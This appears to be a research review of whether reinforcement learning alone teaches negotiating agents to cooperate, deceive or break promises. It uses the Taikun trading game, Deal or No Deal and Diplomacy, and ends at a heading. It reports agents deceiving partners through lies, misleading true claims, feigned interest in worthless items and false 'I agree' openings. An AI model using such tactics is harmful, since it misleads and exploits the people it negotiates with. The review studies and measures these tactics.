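# Whether reinforcement learning alone produces cooperation and deception in negotiation games

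## The games, the training and what "reinforcement learning alone" means

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely. Some of RL's best-known successes came in games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other side's loss. In negotiation games, the players' interests conflict only partly, since a buyer and a seller who cannot agree on a price both get nothing. A self-interested player therefore has reasons to cooperate, but also to mislead, hold out and break promises. The open question is which of these behaviours RL produces when the score counts only the player's own gains, and whether honesty and promise-keeping need something more. This matters in practice because developers increasingly deploy agents built on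 language models to deal with people and with one another, as Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) point out in *Used Car Salesbots?*.

### How the training works

In RL, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that the experiment's designer assigns to outcomes. The agent's policy is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In most current work the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. In a negotiation game an action can be a move, an offer or a message.

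Training aims to maximize the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step to the end of the game. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, applied once for each step of delay. For example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86 (Murphy 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues for another step. The choice of γ matters for promise-keeping because an agent trained with a low γ gets almost no signal from a partner's later retaliation.

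Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, plays one game through with the current policy, records what happened, and then updates the parameters θ:

θ ← θ + η Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ; θ)

Here π(aₖ | sₖ; θ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step k, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability. Gₖ is the return from step k onwards, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The update makes each action in the game more likely if what followed was good and less likely if what followed was bad, in proportion to how good or bad it was. Practical versions subtract a baseline from Gₖ, commonly an estimate of the usual return from that situation, so that "good" means "better than usual". If a bargaining agent usually earns 2 points and has just earned 5, every offer and message on the way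 to that deal becomes somewhat more likely, including the ones that had nothing to do with the result. These accidental adjustments tend to average out only over many games.

The formula has no term for truth or for the other player's welfare, so a false sentence that preceded a good deal gains probability exactly as a true one would. Whether true or false messages become more common depends on which tend to precede higher returns, and that depends on the game and the other players.

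### Several learners at once

A negotiation has at least one co-player, which is any other agent in the game, whether rival, partner or both. Each co-player has its own reward. The most direct way to train all the agents is to give each one a standard RL algorithm and let it treat the others as a fixed part of the environment. This report uses the term naive multi-agent RL for this approach, which Murphy calls independent learning.

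The approach is naive because the other agents' policies also change during training, so the same offer can lead to different results. A demand for nine tenths of the goods may succeed early in training, when the co-player still accepts almost anything, and fail later, once the co-player has learned to refuse. Experience from earlier games therefore becomes outdated. A naive learner also ignores how its current behavior affects what its co-players learn.

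Policy-gradient learners that train together may therefore never settle on fixed policies. Murphy reports a mathematical result for the simplest case, a game played once by two players with two actions each. If both learn in vanishingly small steps, their policies do not always converge, but if they do, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Such an equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for either player.

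Much also depends on whom the agent trains against. In self-play, it trains against current or earlier copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes versions that use only the latest copy, versions that draw evenly from all past copies, and versions that favour the copies the agent finds hardest to beat. Self-play has been proved to reach a Nash equilibrium in games of pure conflict with no hidden information, such as chess. Murphy warns that in other games it can cycle through strategies without settling on one, and the negotiation games below are among these. In bargaining, self-play also exposes the agent only to its own habits, so a way of splitting the goods that works with a copy may fail with an unfamiliar partner.

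Training against a fixed co-player, one that does not learn, reduces the problem to ordinary single-agent RL. The ideal result is a best response, the policy that earns the most against that co-player, so it depends heavily on which co-player the designer chooses. If the co-player accepts every offer, the best response is to demand everything. The best response to one that walks away from lopsided offers is to make balanced ones, and any fairness in the outcome then comes from the co-player's behavior.

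Between these arrangements is training with a varied pool of co-players, which may include the agent's own past versions, separately trained agents and hand-written programs. The agent meets many of them in turn. A trick that exploits one may lose points against another, so a good policy has to be robust or adapt during the game to the co-player it has met.

### Four games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment between cooperating and defecting, and neither knows what the other will do. It is the standard example of a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so. With the usual points, the payoffs are as follows (own points first):

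| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 2 points more against a cooperator and 1 point more against a defector, so in a single round mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer 3 points to 1. Repeating the game changes the incentives because a policy can respond to earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat, the best-known such policy, begins by cooperating and then copies the co-player's previous move. Against it, a constant defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, while a constant cooperator earns 3 in every round. With discounting, constant cooperation is worth more than constant defection when γ exceeds 1/2, and more than alternating between the two moves when γ exceeds 2/3. A selfish player that values future rewards enough therefore has reason to cooperate,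 provided that its co-player retaliates.

Dividing a pool of items is closer to what people mean by negotiation. Two players see the same goods, for example three books, two hats and a ball, and must agree on who takes what. Each has private values for the items, and if they fail to agree, both get zero. Suppose the first player values a book at 1 point, a hat at 3 and the ball at 1, while the second values a book at 2, a hat at 0 and the ball at 4. The whole pool is then worth 10 points to either player. Giving the hats to the first player and the rest to the second yields 6 and 10 points. A split that looks more even, with two books and a hat for the first player and a book, a hat and the ball for the second, yields only 5 and 6. To find the better division, the players have to learn something about each other's values. But each has a reason to misrepresent its own, because a player who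 seems to be giving up a lot can ask for a lot in return.

Bargaining over a price is a simpler problem because it involves only one good. Each side has a reservation price, the worst price at which it would still trade. In the example that Miceli-Barone and colleagues use, the good is a kilogram of rice, which the buyer could get on the open market for 2 dollars and the seller could sell there for 1. Both sides prefer any price in between to no deal, and the 1-dollar gap is the surplus they divide. At 1.50 dollars each side gains 50 cents. This equal split is also the Nash bargaining solution, the price that maximizes the product of the two gains. In each round of their version, buyer and seller simultaneously submit a numerical offer and a free-text message. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two numbers; if the rounds run out first,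 both sides get zero. The size of the surplus does not depend on the price, so once a deal is certain, every cent one side gains is a cent the other loses. Messages about a price can therefore only change the division or prevent a deal, whereas negotiators dividing a pool of items can increase the total by discussing them. Either side can gain by misleading the other. For example, a seller who persuades the buyer that the lowest acceptable price is 1.60 dollars can offer to split the difference at 1.80 and keep 80 cents of the surplus.

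Diplomacy is a board game for up to seven players, each in command of a European great power in 1901. The map has 34 supply centres, which allow their owners to keep armies and fleets, and a player who holds 18 wins. There are no dice and all units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from other units. These may belong to another player, so alliances are very useful. Before each set of moves the players talk, in private if they like. Then they write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. An ally who promised support can attack instead, and the victim learns of it only when the orders are revealed. Because the number of centres is fixed, players can eventually gain more only by taking them from each other, so even a loyal ally will at some point have a reason to attack. Researchers also use a simpler version without conversation, called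 no-press Diplomacy.

### Talk and agreements

The games differ in whether what players say can bind them. Cheap talk consists of messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs, while a binding agreement is enforced by the rules of the game. Suppose the players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can talk before they move. A promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs, so each player still earns more by defecting, whatever the other has promised. If the rules also let them sign a contract that commits them both to cooperating, and both expect to defect without it, they each get 3 points by signing and 1 point otherwise, so a wholly selfish player signs. This kind of cooperation requires neither honesty nor trust, because the rules enforce the contract.

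Cheap talk can still carry information. A true statement about one's own values can help both speaker and listener when their interests overlap, as they do over the hats and the ball, but the listener has good reason to discount such claims when interests clash, as they do over the price of the rice. Many bargaining games combine cheap talk with binding offers. In the version of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the messages are cheap talk and the numerical offers settle the deal, so a rice seller can mislead the buyer about costs (whether that amounts to deception depends on a disputed definition) but cannot go back on a price once bid and ask have met. In Diplomacy no agreement is binding, so players can also break promises to their allies.

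### What "alone" can mean

In the strictest sense, an agent trained by reinforcement learning alone starts from random parameters, is rewarded only for its own points, and plays with agents trained the same way, under rules that don't enforce promises. Experiments often add one or more of three ingredients to this setup.

- Prior training on human data. The policy may begin by imitating records of human play, or it may be a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of human text, with all the haggling, bluffing and appeals to fairness which that text contains. Some designers also penalise the policy for drifting far from its starting point, which keeps human habits in place during RL. An agent that has to argue in English can hardly do without this ingredient, since a network with random parameters has no language to argue in.
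- Co-players or rules chosen by the designer. Examples are a fixed partner that retaliates, a pool that includes cooperative agents, a contract that the game enforces, or a visible record of how each player behaved before.
- A reward altered to include values. A prosocial reward counts the co-player's gains as well as the agent's own. If it counts them in full, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 6 to each player and exploiting a cooperator only 5, and the dilemma disappears. A designer can also subtract points for lies or broken agreements.

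Co-players and rules are the hardest ingredient to delimit, because every game has rules that somebody chose. A reasonable test is whether the choice makes cooperation benefit the agent where it otherwise would not. By that test, long-run repetition against a retaliating partner counts as an addition, but a much milder one than a prosocial reward, because the agent still maximises only its own score. Cooperation under those conditions is therefore some evidence of what self-interest can support, while cooperation that arises because the reward includes the other side's gains is very little evidence of it.

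Training on human data makes it harder to tell whether RL caused an agent's bad behaviour, just as it does for good behaviour. If a language model misleads a buyer after RL, it may have learned to do so from its training text, the reward, or both. Comparing the same model before and after RL helps to separate these causes, but it shows only how the reward changed a policy that could already haggle. How to interpret each experiment in the later sections therefore depends on what the agent had learned before RL, whom it played, what the rules enforced and exactly what the reward counted.

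## How cooperation, deception and broken promises are measured

Cooperation is easier to measure than honesty because every game ends in points that researchers can add up. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, define cooperative policies as those that maximise the sum of both players' payoffs. By that measure, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma scores 6 points a round and mutual defection scores 2. But totals from different games are hard to compare, and in a game of pure conflict the total is always zero, as *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) points out.

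One remedy is to report the share of the best possible joint payoff that agents achieve. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents divide hats, books and balls whose values both sides knew. Some agents were trained with opponent shaping, which accounts for how an agent's actions change what its co-players learn. When paired with copies of themselves, these agents averaged 109.8 points each, about 86% of the maximum. That result is less impressive given that agents that always demanded everything averaged 82.5 points, or roughly 65%.

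A joint payoff also doesn't show how the points were divided. When one player exploits the other in the prisoner's dilemma, their 5 and 0 points still add up to 83% of the best joint payoff. There is also more than one reasonable standard of joint welfare. According to *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), two policies that cooperate by different standards can do badly when they play each other.

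### Cross-play

High payoffs in self-play don't show that an agent can resist exploitation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat and a policy that always cooperates each earn 3 points a round against their own copies, because neither ever meets a defection. Against a constant defector, the policy that always cooperates earns 0 in every round, while tit-for-tat earns 0 only in the first round because it defects from then on.

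A cross-play table shows such differences by pairing each policy with cooperators, with defectors and with itself. Piche and colleagues built one for a game they call Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins every round. Each player holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then simultaneously claim a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their claims. Honest players who give all the coins to whoever values them more average 50 points each per round. If both players always claim everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5 points.

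| Average points per round | With a cooperator | With a defector | With its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator (rewarded for both players' points) | 49.9 | 17.5 | 49.9 |
| Defector (rewarded for its own points) | 50.6 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Opponent-shaping agent | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

The cooperators have the best self-play scores in the table, but against defectors they earn 10 points less than another defector would. The opponent-shaping agents lose little against defectors. Against cooperators they earn 44.9 points while their partners get only 37.1, a mild form of exploitation that would not be visible in the self-play scores or the scores against defectors. Some researchers deliberately look for such exploitation. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes a search for strategies that cooperate with copies of themselves,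 resist defectors and exploit unconditional cooperators.

Lerer and Peysakhovich summarize a cross-play table in three numbers. Let S₁(X, Y) and S₂(X, Y) be the first and second players' average payoffs when policy X plays against policy Y. C stands for a pure cooperator and D for a pure defector.

- SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X) is what X earns with its own copy.
- Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D) is negative if a defector can exploit X.
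- IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D) is what a partner of X gains by cooperating instead of defecting.

In the game Coins, a player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. On these measures, a pure cooperator scored 68 on SelfMatch, −58 on Safety and −41 on IncentC. An agent modelled on tit-for-tat scored 63, −16 and 33. It did slightly worse in self-play, but its partners did better by cooperating than by cheating.

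A fixed defector is a fairly weak test, since a cleverer opponent might exploit the policy. A harder test is to freeze the policy and train a new selfish learner against it. When Piche and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI language model set to low reasoning effort, the learner began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. A learner trained the same way against the opponent-shaping agents found no way to exploit them and ended up cooperating.

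The choice of partner can also change a cooperative agent's behaviour. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger language models cooperated 100% of the time with copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, but fell into mutual defection when they met a smaller model that defected. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) test agents more broadly in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, placing them among unfamiliar co-players and measuring their average return. Researchers can use the same games to check whether the tested agents harm their co-players. Agents trained to maximise collective reward often did worse with strangers than agents trained on individual reward, so a prosocial reward does not guarantee robust cooperation.

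### Three levels of claim about deception

Payoffs are a poor measure of honesty because agents can be greedy without lying. In Trust-and-Split, the agents that Piche and colleagues trained on their own rewards truthfully told each other which hand they held, then claimed all the coins.

Claims that an agent deceived someone come in three strengths. The weakest is that the agent said something false, which can be checked against the facts of the game. In experiments where language models haggle over a price, researchers have refined this into an honesty scale from 0 to 4. A stronger claim is that the statement made the listener's belief less accurate, which requires evidence about the listener. The strongest is that the speaker meant to mislead, which requires evidence about why the speaker chose those words.

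*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Applying this definition requires evidence from many interactions that listeners regularly end up with false beliefs and that these beliefs serve whatever the system's training rewarded. It does not require proof that the system had the goal of misleading anyone.

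Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition that requires intention. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it: agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it. Belief and intention each have a behavioural test. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. An agent intends an outcome if it chose one policy over another to secure that outcome, so that it would no longer mind switching policies if the outcome were guaranteed.

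Their example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the other player sees this and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In equilibrium it always defends, and the other player attacks only after a retreat. A weak signaller therefore earns 2 points by defending, but would earn only 1 by retreating honestly.

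When the signaller is weak, the other player holds back as it would if it had observed strength, whereas it would have attacked if it had observed weakness. By the behavioural test, it therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong, which the signaller does not believe. The signaller also acts with intention. It defends to prevent the attack, since it would retreat and collect 3 points if the other player were certain not to attack. Establishing this in a real experiment requires changing what each agent observes and seeing how it acts, then working out what the signaller would choose if the other player's decision were fixed. Sahbane and colleagues could check every possible case because their games were tiny.

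The war game also shows that "made worse" depends on what the belief is compared with. The signaller defends whatever its type, so seeing it defend leaves the other player's estimate of the probability that it is strong at 0.9. That belief is no worse than it would have been without a signal, but much worse than after an honest one. The choice of comparison therefore matters for any measure at this level, including belief misalignment, the gap between what a listener believes and the truth.

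### Whether programs can lie

Words such as "lie" and "intend" seem to imply that programs have minds, and it is controversial whether current AI systems have beliefs or goals. Park and colleagues say their definition doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns regular patterns of behaviour and their effects on others. They also argue that even if language models only play roles, as some critics hold, a model playing a deceptive role still misleads the listener. Ward and colleagues keep the words "belief" and "intention" in their definition but tie them to what an agent does or would do under changed conditions, and even the minimal learners in the war game meet this definition.

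This reply works, but it makes the weaker definition very broad. Park and colleagues also call a chatbot deceptive if it repeats common misconceptions from its training text or agrees with whatever a user thinks. Finding deception by their definition therefore doesn't show that RL taught the agent to deceive.

### Lies, bluffs, errors and broken promises

The seller of rice from the earlier example, whose reservation price is 1 dollar, could mislead or disappoint a buyer in several ways.

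| Behaviour | What the seller does |
|---|---|
| Lie | Claims that 1.60 is the lowest possible price, knowing that it is 1 dollar |
| Misleading truth | Mentions that the last customer paid 1.90, but not that this was for better rice |
| Withholding | Keeps quiet about a fall in the market price |
| Bluff | Rejects 1.50 as if ready to walk away, while prepared to accept it next round |
| Error | Claims that 1.60 is the lowest possible price after misreading its own costs |
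| Broken promise | Agrees to charge 1.20 next week, then asks for 1.50 |

A lie and an error may use the same words. On the traditional definition that Park and colleagues cite, a liar says something it believes to be false and intends the listener to believe it, so only evidence about the speaker can distinguish a lie from an error. Fact-checking can't detect a misleading statement that is true, and withholding information may leave no statement to check. Detecting either requires examining what the listener came to believe. Bluffs can work through actions alone, as when the poker program Pluribus bet in a way that made human players fold. Poker players expect bluffs, which affects how much to blame the bluffer but not whether the false belief arose.

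Broken promises are the easiest to count because researchers only have to compare an agreement with what the agent did later. They have done this for games played by Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program. The count doesn't show whether the agent was insincere from the start. Park and colleagues distinguish premeditated deception, in which the speaker never meant to keep a commitment, from betrayal, in which the speaker drops a sincere commitment once it stops being useful.

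### Whether anyone is listening

A message can mislead only a listener who takes notice of it. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, call it positive signalling when an agent's messages depend statistically on what it has observed or is about to do, and positive listening when a message changes what the recipient does. A common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

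Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of actions and messages, and is zero if the message reveals nothing about the action. To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues hold the situation fixed, swap one message for another, and calculate how much the recipient's choice of action depends on the message. They call this the causal influence of communication.

The experimenters then trained pairs of agents with REINFORCE on games whose payoffs changed at random every round. Each agent could send a symbol before moving. In the smallest games, with two actions each, speaker consistency reached 0.202, and one agent seemed to announce its moves. But when the experimenters replaced every message with a random one before delivery, speaker consistency was still 0.198. In 89% of these games, changing the message had practically no effect on the recipient. The apparent signalling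 was a side effect of using the same network layers to produce both moves and messages. With separate networks, speaker consistency fell to 0.028. The agents could also see all the payoffs, so messages could add little information.

The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) likewise warns that a recipient may ignore even very informative messages. An informative message can also be dishonest: if an agent always says the opposite of the truth, a listener who has noticed the pattern can work out the truth. The signaller in the war game always defends, which reveals nothing about its type but deceives the other player whenever the signaller is weak. Signalling tests therefore can't identify deception, but listening tests can rule it out where nobody responded to the message.

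### Detecting deceptive proposals in Diplomacy

Another approach is to ask who would profit if a proposal were a trap. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, automated this for Diplomacy with a method called counterfactual RL against deception. A parser extracts two sets of orders from a message: âᵢ, which the sender j wants the recipient i to give, and âⱼ, which the sender promises in return. The method compares them with aᵢ, the recipient's original plan, and aⱼ, orders by which the sender could betray the recipient. Cicero's value function, a learned estimate u of a player's future reward, supplies three differences:

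- Bait is uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ), the recipient's gain from accepting if the sender keeps its word.
- Switch is uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ), the recipient's loss if the sender betrays it.
- Edge is uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ), the traitor's gain from having its proposal accepted.

A classifier combines these numbers with the wording of the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained and tested it on games between humans who had marked their own lies, so the data included the evidence of intent that is usually missing. In a test on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies, it flagged 20 messages, and 19 of those were lies (precision 0.95, recall 0.238). A Llama language model prompted to judge the messages directly caught 55% of the lies, but over 90% of the messages it flagged were not lies.

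The high precision is based on only 20 flagged messages, and the method missed three quarters of the lies although its stated aim was to catch as many as possible. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal in a form it could analyse. Bait, Switch and Edge measure the opportunity for deception, which an honest player may also have. In the method's one false alarm, Germany could have profited from betraying Russia but kept its word.

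A second test used games that included Cicero, where nobody had marked which messages were lies. Human reviewers instead compared the senders' commitments with their final orders and confirmed 73% of the flagged messages. This method identifies broken promises, which are not necessarily lies, since a sender may have changed its mind after writing.

### One false claim at three levels

Suppose two agents are dividing the three books, two hats and ball from the earlier example. Each book is worth 1 point to the listener and 2 to the speaker, each hat is worth 3 to the listener and 0 to the speaker, and the ball is worth 1 to the listener and 4 to the speaker. The listener is about to ask for both hats and a book, which would give it 7 points and the speaker 8. The speaker writes, "The hats matter most to me, but you can have both if I get everything else." The listener takes this for a concession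 and accepts. The listener now gets 6 points and the speaker 10. The total has risen from 15 to 16, so cooperation would appear to have improved if it were measured by joint payoff.

The experimenter assigned the values and knows that hats are worth nothing to the speaker, so they can easily tell that the statement is false. This would be less clear if the speaker had written only that it would like the hats.

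The experimenter could ask the listener to estimate the speaker's value for a hat before and after the message. If the estimate rises from 2 points to 4 when the true value is 0, the claim made the listener's belief less accurate. Another test is to replay the game from the same point with a neutral message. If the listener then insists on the book, the claim changed its decision. If it still settles for the hats, the claim was false but didn't affect the deal.

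If the agent regularly created false beliefs about worthless items over many such games and won better deals as a result, that would be evidence of deception in Park and colleagues' sense. An agent that claimed to want hats at random, whatever they were worth to it, would not show this pattern.

To apply the definition that requires intention, the experimenter makes the listener accept the two hats whatever it hears. An honest message then also earns the speaker 10 points, so lying no longer has an advantage. This indicates that the speaker lied to get the listener's agreement. The speaker's willingness to give both hats away also fits valuing them at zero, so it was not acting as if it believed its own claim. The experimenter has to compare the payoffs rather than wait for the lying to stop, because RL now rewards the true and false messages equally and the speaker may keep lying even after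 further training.

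## Misleading talk learned from a reward for winning: a trading game and Deal or No Deal

One of the first experiments on learned deception, described in Efstathiou and Lemon's *Learning non-cooperative dialogue behaviours* (2014), gave its agent a short list of fixed sentences because early dialogue systems could not compose their own. The agent played a trading game called Taikun and was rewarded only for the result. Three years later, researchers at Facebook trained agents that wrote their own English while dividing books, hats and balls. Both teams reported that their agents had learned to mislead, but the experiments differ in how much of the misleading talk people had supplied.

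### Taikun

Two players trade wheat, rock and sheep, and each starts with one unit of every resource. The learning agent needs 4 wheat and 5 rocks to win, while its adversary needs 4 wheat and 5 sheep. In every round the game secretly changes one of each player's resources, either adding two units or removing one, so neither player knows what the other holds. Each player may then propose a one-for-one swap, which the other accepts or refuses.

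The agent sees only whose turn it is and how many units it holds of each of the three resources, from 0 to 19, which gives 20 × 20 × 20 × 2 = 16,000 states. It has seven basic moves: the six possible swaps and doing nothing. A second version adds three manipulative moves: "I really need wheat", "I really need rock" and "I really need sheep". A win earns 1,000 points, a draw 500 and a loss −100, regardless of what the agent has said. The agent learns by SARSA, which estimates the reward each move leads to in each state and then favours the moves with the highest estimates.

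The adversary follows hand-written trading rules and does not learn. Its basic form ignores talk, while a gullible form treats what it hears as true. After hearing "I really need rock", the gullible form becomes less likely to hand over rock and more likely to hand over wheat or sheep. In two further experiments, Efstathiou and Lemon made the gullible adversary wary. The first manipulative claim carries a one-in-ten risk of exposure, and the risk rises with every claim until exposure is certain at the tenth. An exposed agent either gets no more trades or loses the game at once.

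| Adversary | Agent's extra moves | Agent wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores talk | None | 49.5% | 45.6% |
| Gullible | Three claims | 59.2% | 39.8% |
| Wary, stops trading | Three claims | 53.2% | 45.2% |
| Wary, wins on exposure | Three claims | 36.1% | 61.2% |

Manipulation raised the agent's win rate against the gullible adversary by almost 10 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the gain as an additional 15.47% of games, but that figure is the increase in the agent's lead over the adversary, which grew from 3.9 to 19.4 percentage points.

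Most of the misleading claims were literally true. The agent claimed 87,123 times that it needed rock and 68,974 times that it needed wheat, and both were among its goals. It told the outright lie, that it needed sheep, only 18 times. The true claims misled by implication, because a player who really needs rock seems not to care about sheep. The adversary therefore gave sheep away more freely, even though it needed them to win. According to Efstathiou and Lemon, the agent collected these sheep and then offered them back selectively in exchange for rock.

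Small changes in training were enough to make the agent lie rather than mislead with true statements. In *Learning non-cooperative behaviour for dialogue agents*, Efstathiou and Lemon describe a variant trained on 5.5 million games instead of 1.5 million, with a simpler form of SARSA and the same reward for a draw as for a win. Manipulation raised this agent's win rate from 49.2% to 55.6%, and it often falsely claimed to need sheep.

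The risk of exposure did not make the agent honest either. When exposure meant losing the game, it almost stopped making the two true claims but told the sheep lie 19,435 times. It would have done much better by avoiding all three claims, which should have won it about 49.5% of games. Efstathiou and Lemon trained this agent for only 350,000 games and expected it to improve with more training. Its lies therefore reflect unfinished learning and are not evidence that lying helped it win.

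Much of the deception was in place before training began. The experimenters wrote the manipulative sentences and decided how the adversary would react to them. The agent handled "I really need rock" as a numbered move and learned in which states that move tended to precede a win. The adversary could not learn to ignore such messages. Efstathiou and Lemon defend its gullibility by showing that adversaries that always withheld wheat or rock, and otherwise traded at random, did about as well as the rule-based one. This result supports withholding a resource the rival is known to need, but not believing what the rival says it needs. The experiment shows that a reward for winning is enough to select misleading messages when they are available and the opponent believes them.

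### Deal or No Deal: imitation, reward and planning

The agents in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) generated their own sentences. Players divide books, hats and balls under the rules described earlier. The pool holds five to seven items, whose private values add up to 10 for each player. Lewis and colleagues paid online workers to play this game with one another and collected 5,808 dialogues. The workers reached a deal in 80% of them and averaged 6.0 points.

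A neural network first learned to imitate these people. It predicted each next word from one player's item values and the conversation so far, and at the end it predicted the agreed division. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

In the RL stage that followed, one copy of the network negotiated with a second, fixed copy in 4,086 simulated conversations. After each conversation, REINFORCE updated the first copy, using the running average of its scores as the baseline. Lewis and colleagues call this self-play, although the partner was a fixed model trained to imitate people.

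They also added planning, which happens during play and needs no further training. Before each turn, the agent drafts 10 candidate messages and simulates five ways the conversation might continue after each. It sends the message with the highest average simulated score. Planning works with either the imitation network or the one trained by RL.

| Agent | Points against imitation model (agent–partner) | Deals | Points against people (agent–person) | Deals |
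|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4–5.5 | 88% | 4.7–5.8 | 77% |
| RL | 7.1–4.2 | 90% | 4.3–5.0 | 67% |
| Imitation and planning | 7.3–5.1 | 93% | 5.2–5.4 | 72% |
| RL and planning | 8.3–4.2 | 94% | 4.6–4.2 | 57% |

RL raised the agent's score against the imitation model from 5.4 to 7.1, but its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because more negotiations ended without a deal. Lewis and colleagues write that agents trained with RL outperformed the imitation agents in negotiations with humans, but for RL without planning this is true only if failed negotiations are excluded (6.4 points against 6.2). The agents that pursued points tended to reword the same demand. The imitation model usually gave in, but people often preferred to get zero points.

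When RL trained both copies of the agent at once, their language diverged from human language, so the experimenters froze one copy and added a round of imitation training after every four RL updates. With these precautions the drift was small. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of real human dialogues, rose from 5.47 to 5.86.

Planning changed what the agents said much more than RL did. Lewis and colleagues had each system rank 2,083 human messages and checked where the message a person had actually sent came in the list. On average, it came 522nd for the imitation model, 518th after RL and 860th for RL with planning. A place further down the list may reflect a different negotiating strategy, not necessarily worse English.

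### A concession that cost nothing

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which an agent showed interest in an item that was worthless to it and later gave it up as if compromising. In their example dialogue, the pool contains four books, two hats and a ball. The agent, which uses both RL and planning, values each hat at 5 and everything else at 0. The human values each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2.

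The agent first offers the ball in return for everything else, and the human refuses. The agent then says it needs the hats and the human can have the rest, and the human accepts.

| Division | Agent's points | Human's points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's first demand: hats and books | 10 | 2 |
| One hat each, human also takes books and ball | 5 | 8 |
| Final deal: agent takes both hats | 10 | 6 |

The books were worth 4 points to the human, and the agent lost nothing by giving them up. The human could not see the agent's values, so the second offer probably looked like a real concession. That might discourage the human from asking for one of the hats, which would have given the human 2 more points, while the agent would have lost 5.

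The agent said nothing false. Its opening was an offer that at most implied an interest in the books, which is closer to a bluff than a lie. Nobody asked the human what they came to believe, and a plain request for the hats at the start might have led to the same deal, which has the highest joint payoff of any division. The only clearly false statement came from the human, who said that the ball would give them nothing.

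### "Without any explicit human design"

Lewis and colleagues conclude that their agents learned to deceive "without any explicit human design", simply by pursuing their goals. This is right in the narrow sense that the researchers didn't write deceptive sentences for the agents, as Efstathiou and Lemon had done, or reward deception itself.

But the agents had learned to negotiate from people who had been told to try hard to get as many points as possible. Some of those people may also have feigned interest in worthless items. Lewis and colleagues describe them as generally honest but do not say how often they bluffed. If the tactic was already in the human dialogues, RL may have only made it more frequent or not affected it at all.

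It is also unclear how much RL contributed to the printed example, since planning helped choose the agent's messages. Lewis and colleagues point out that planning can favour a deceptive message to which the imitation model assigns a low probability, if the simulated conversations after it go well. An agent could therefore feign interest without having learned to do so from reward. But planning can only choose among messages the network generates, so what the network learned from people still limits the options.

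The same agent often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. This misleading wording may have come from the human data. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such phrases usually appeared near the end of the human dialogues, when the partner rarely kept bargaining. The simulated partners would have reacted the same way, so the phrases seemed to help an offer succeed.

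The largest gap in the evidence is that the paper gives no rate of deception, only selected dialogues showing that it occurred. The experimenters knew every item's value, so they could have counted how often people, the imitation model and each of the other agents demanded worthless items and later conceded them. If the RL agent had done this more often than the imitation model, with planning switched off, that would have supported the claim that reward taught the tactic.

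### Partners that accept too much

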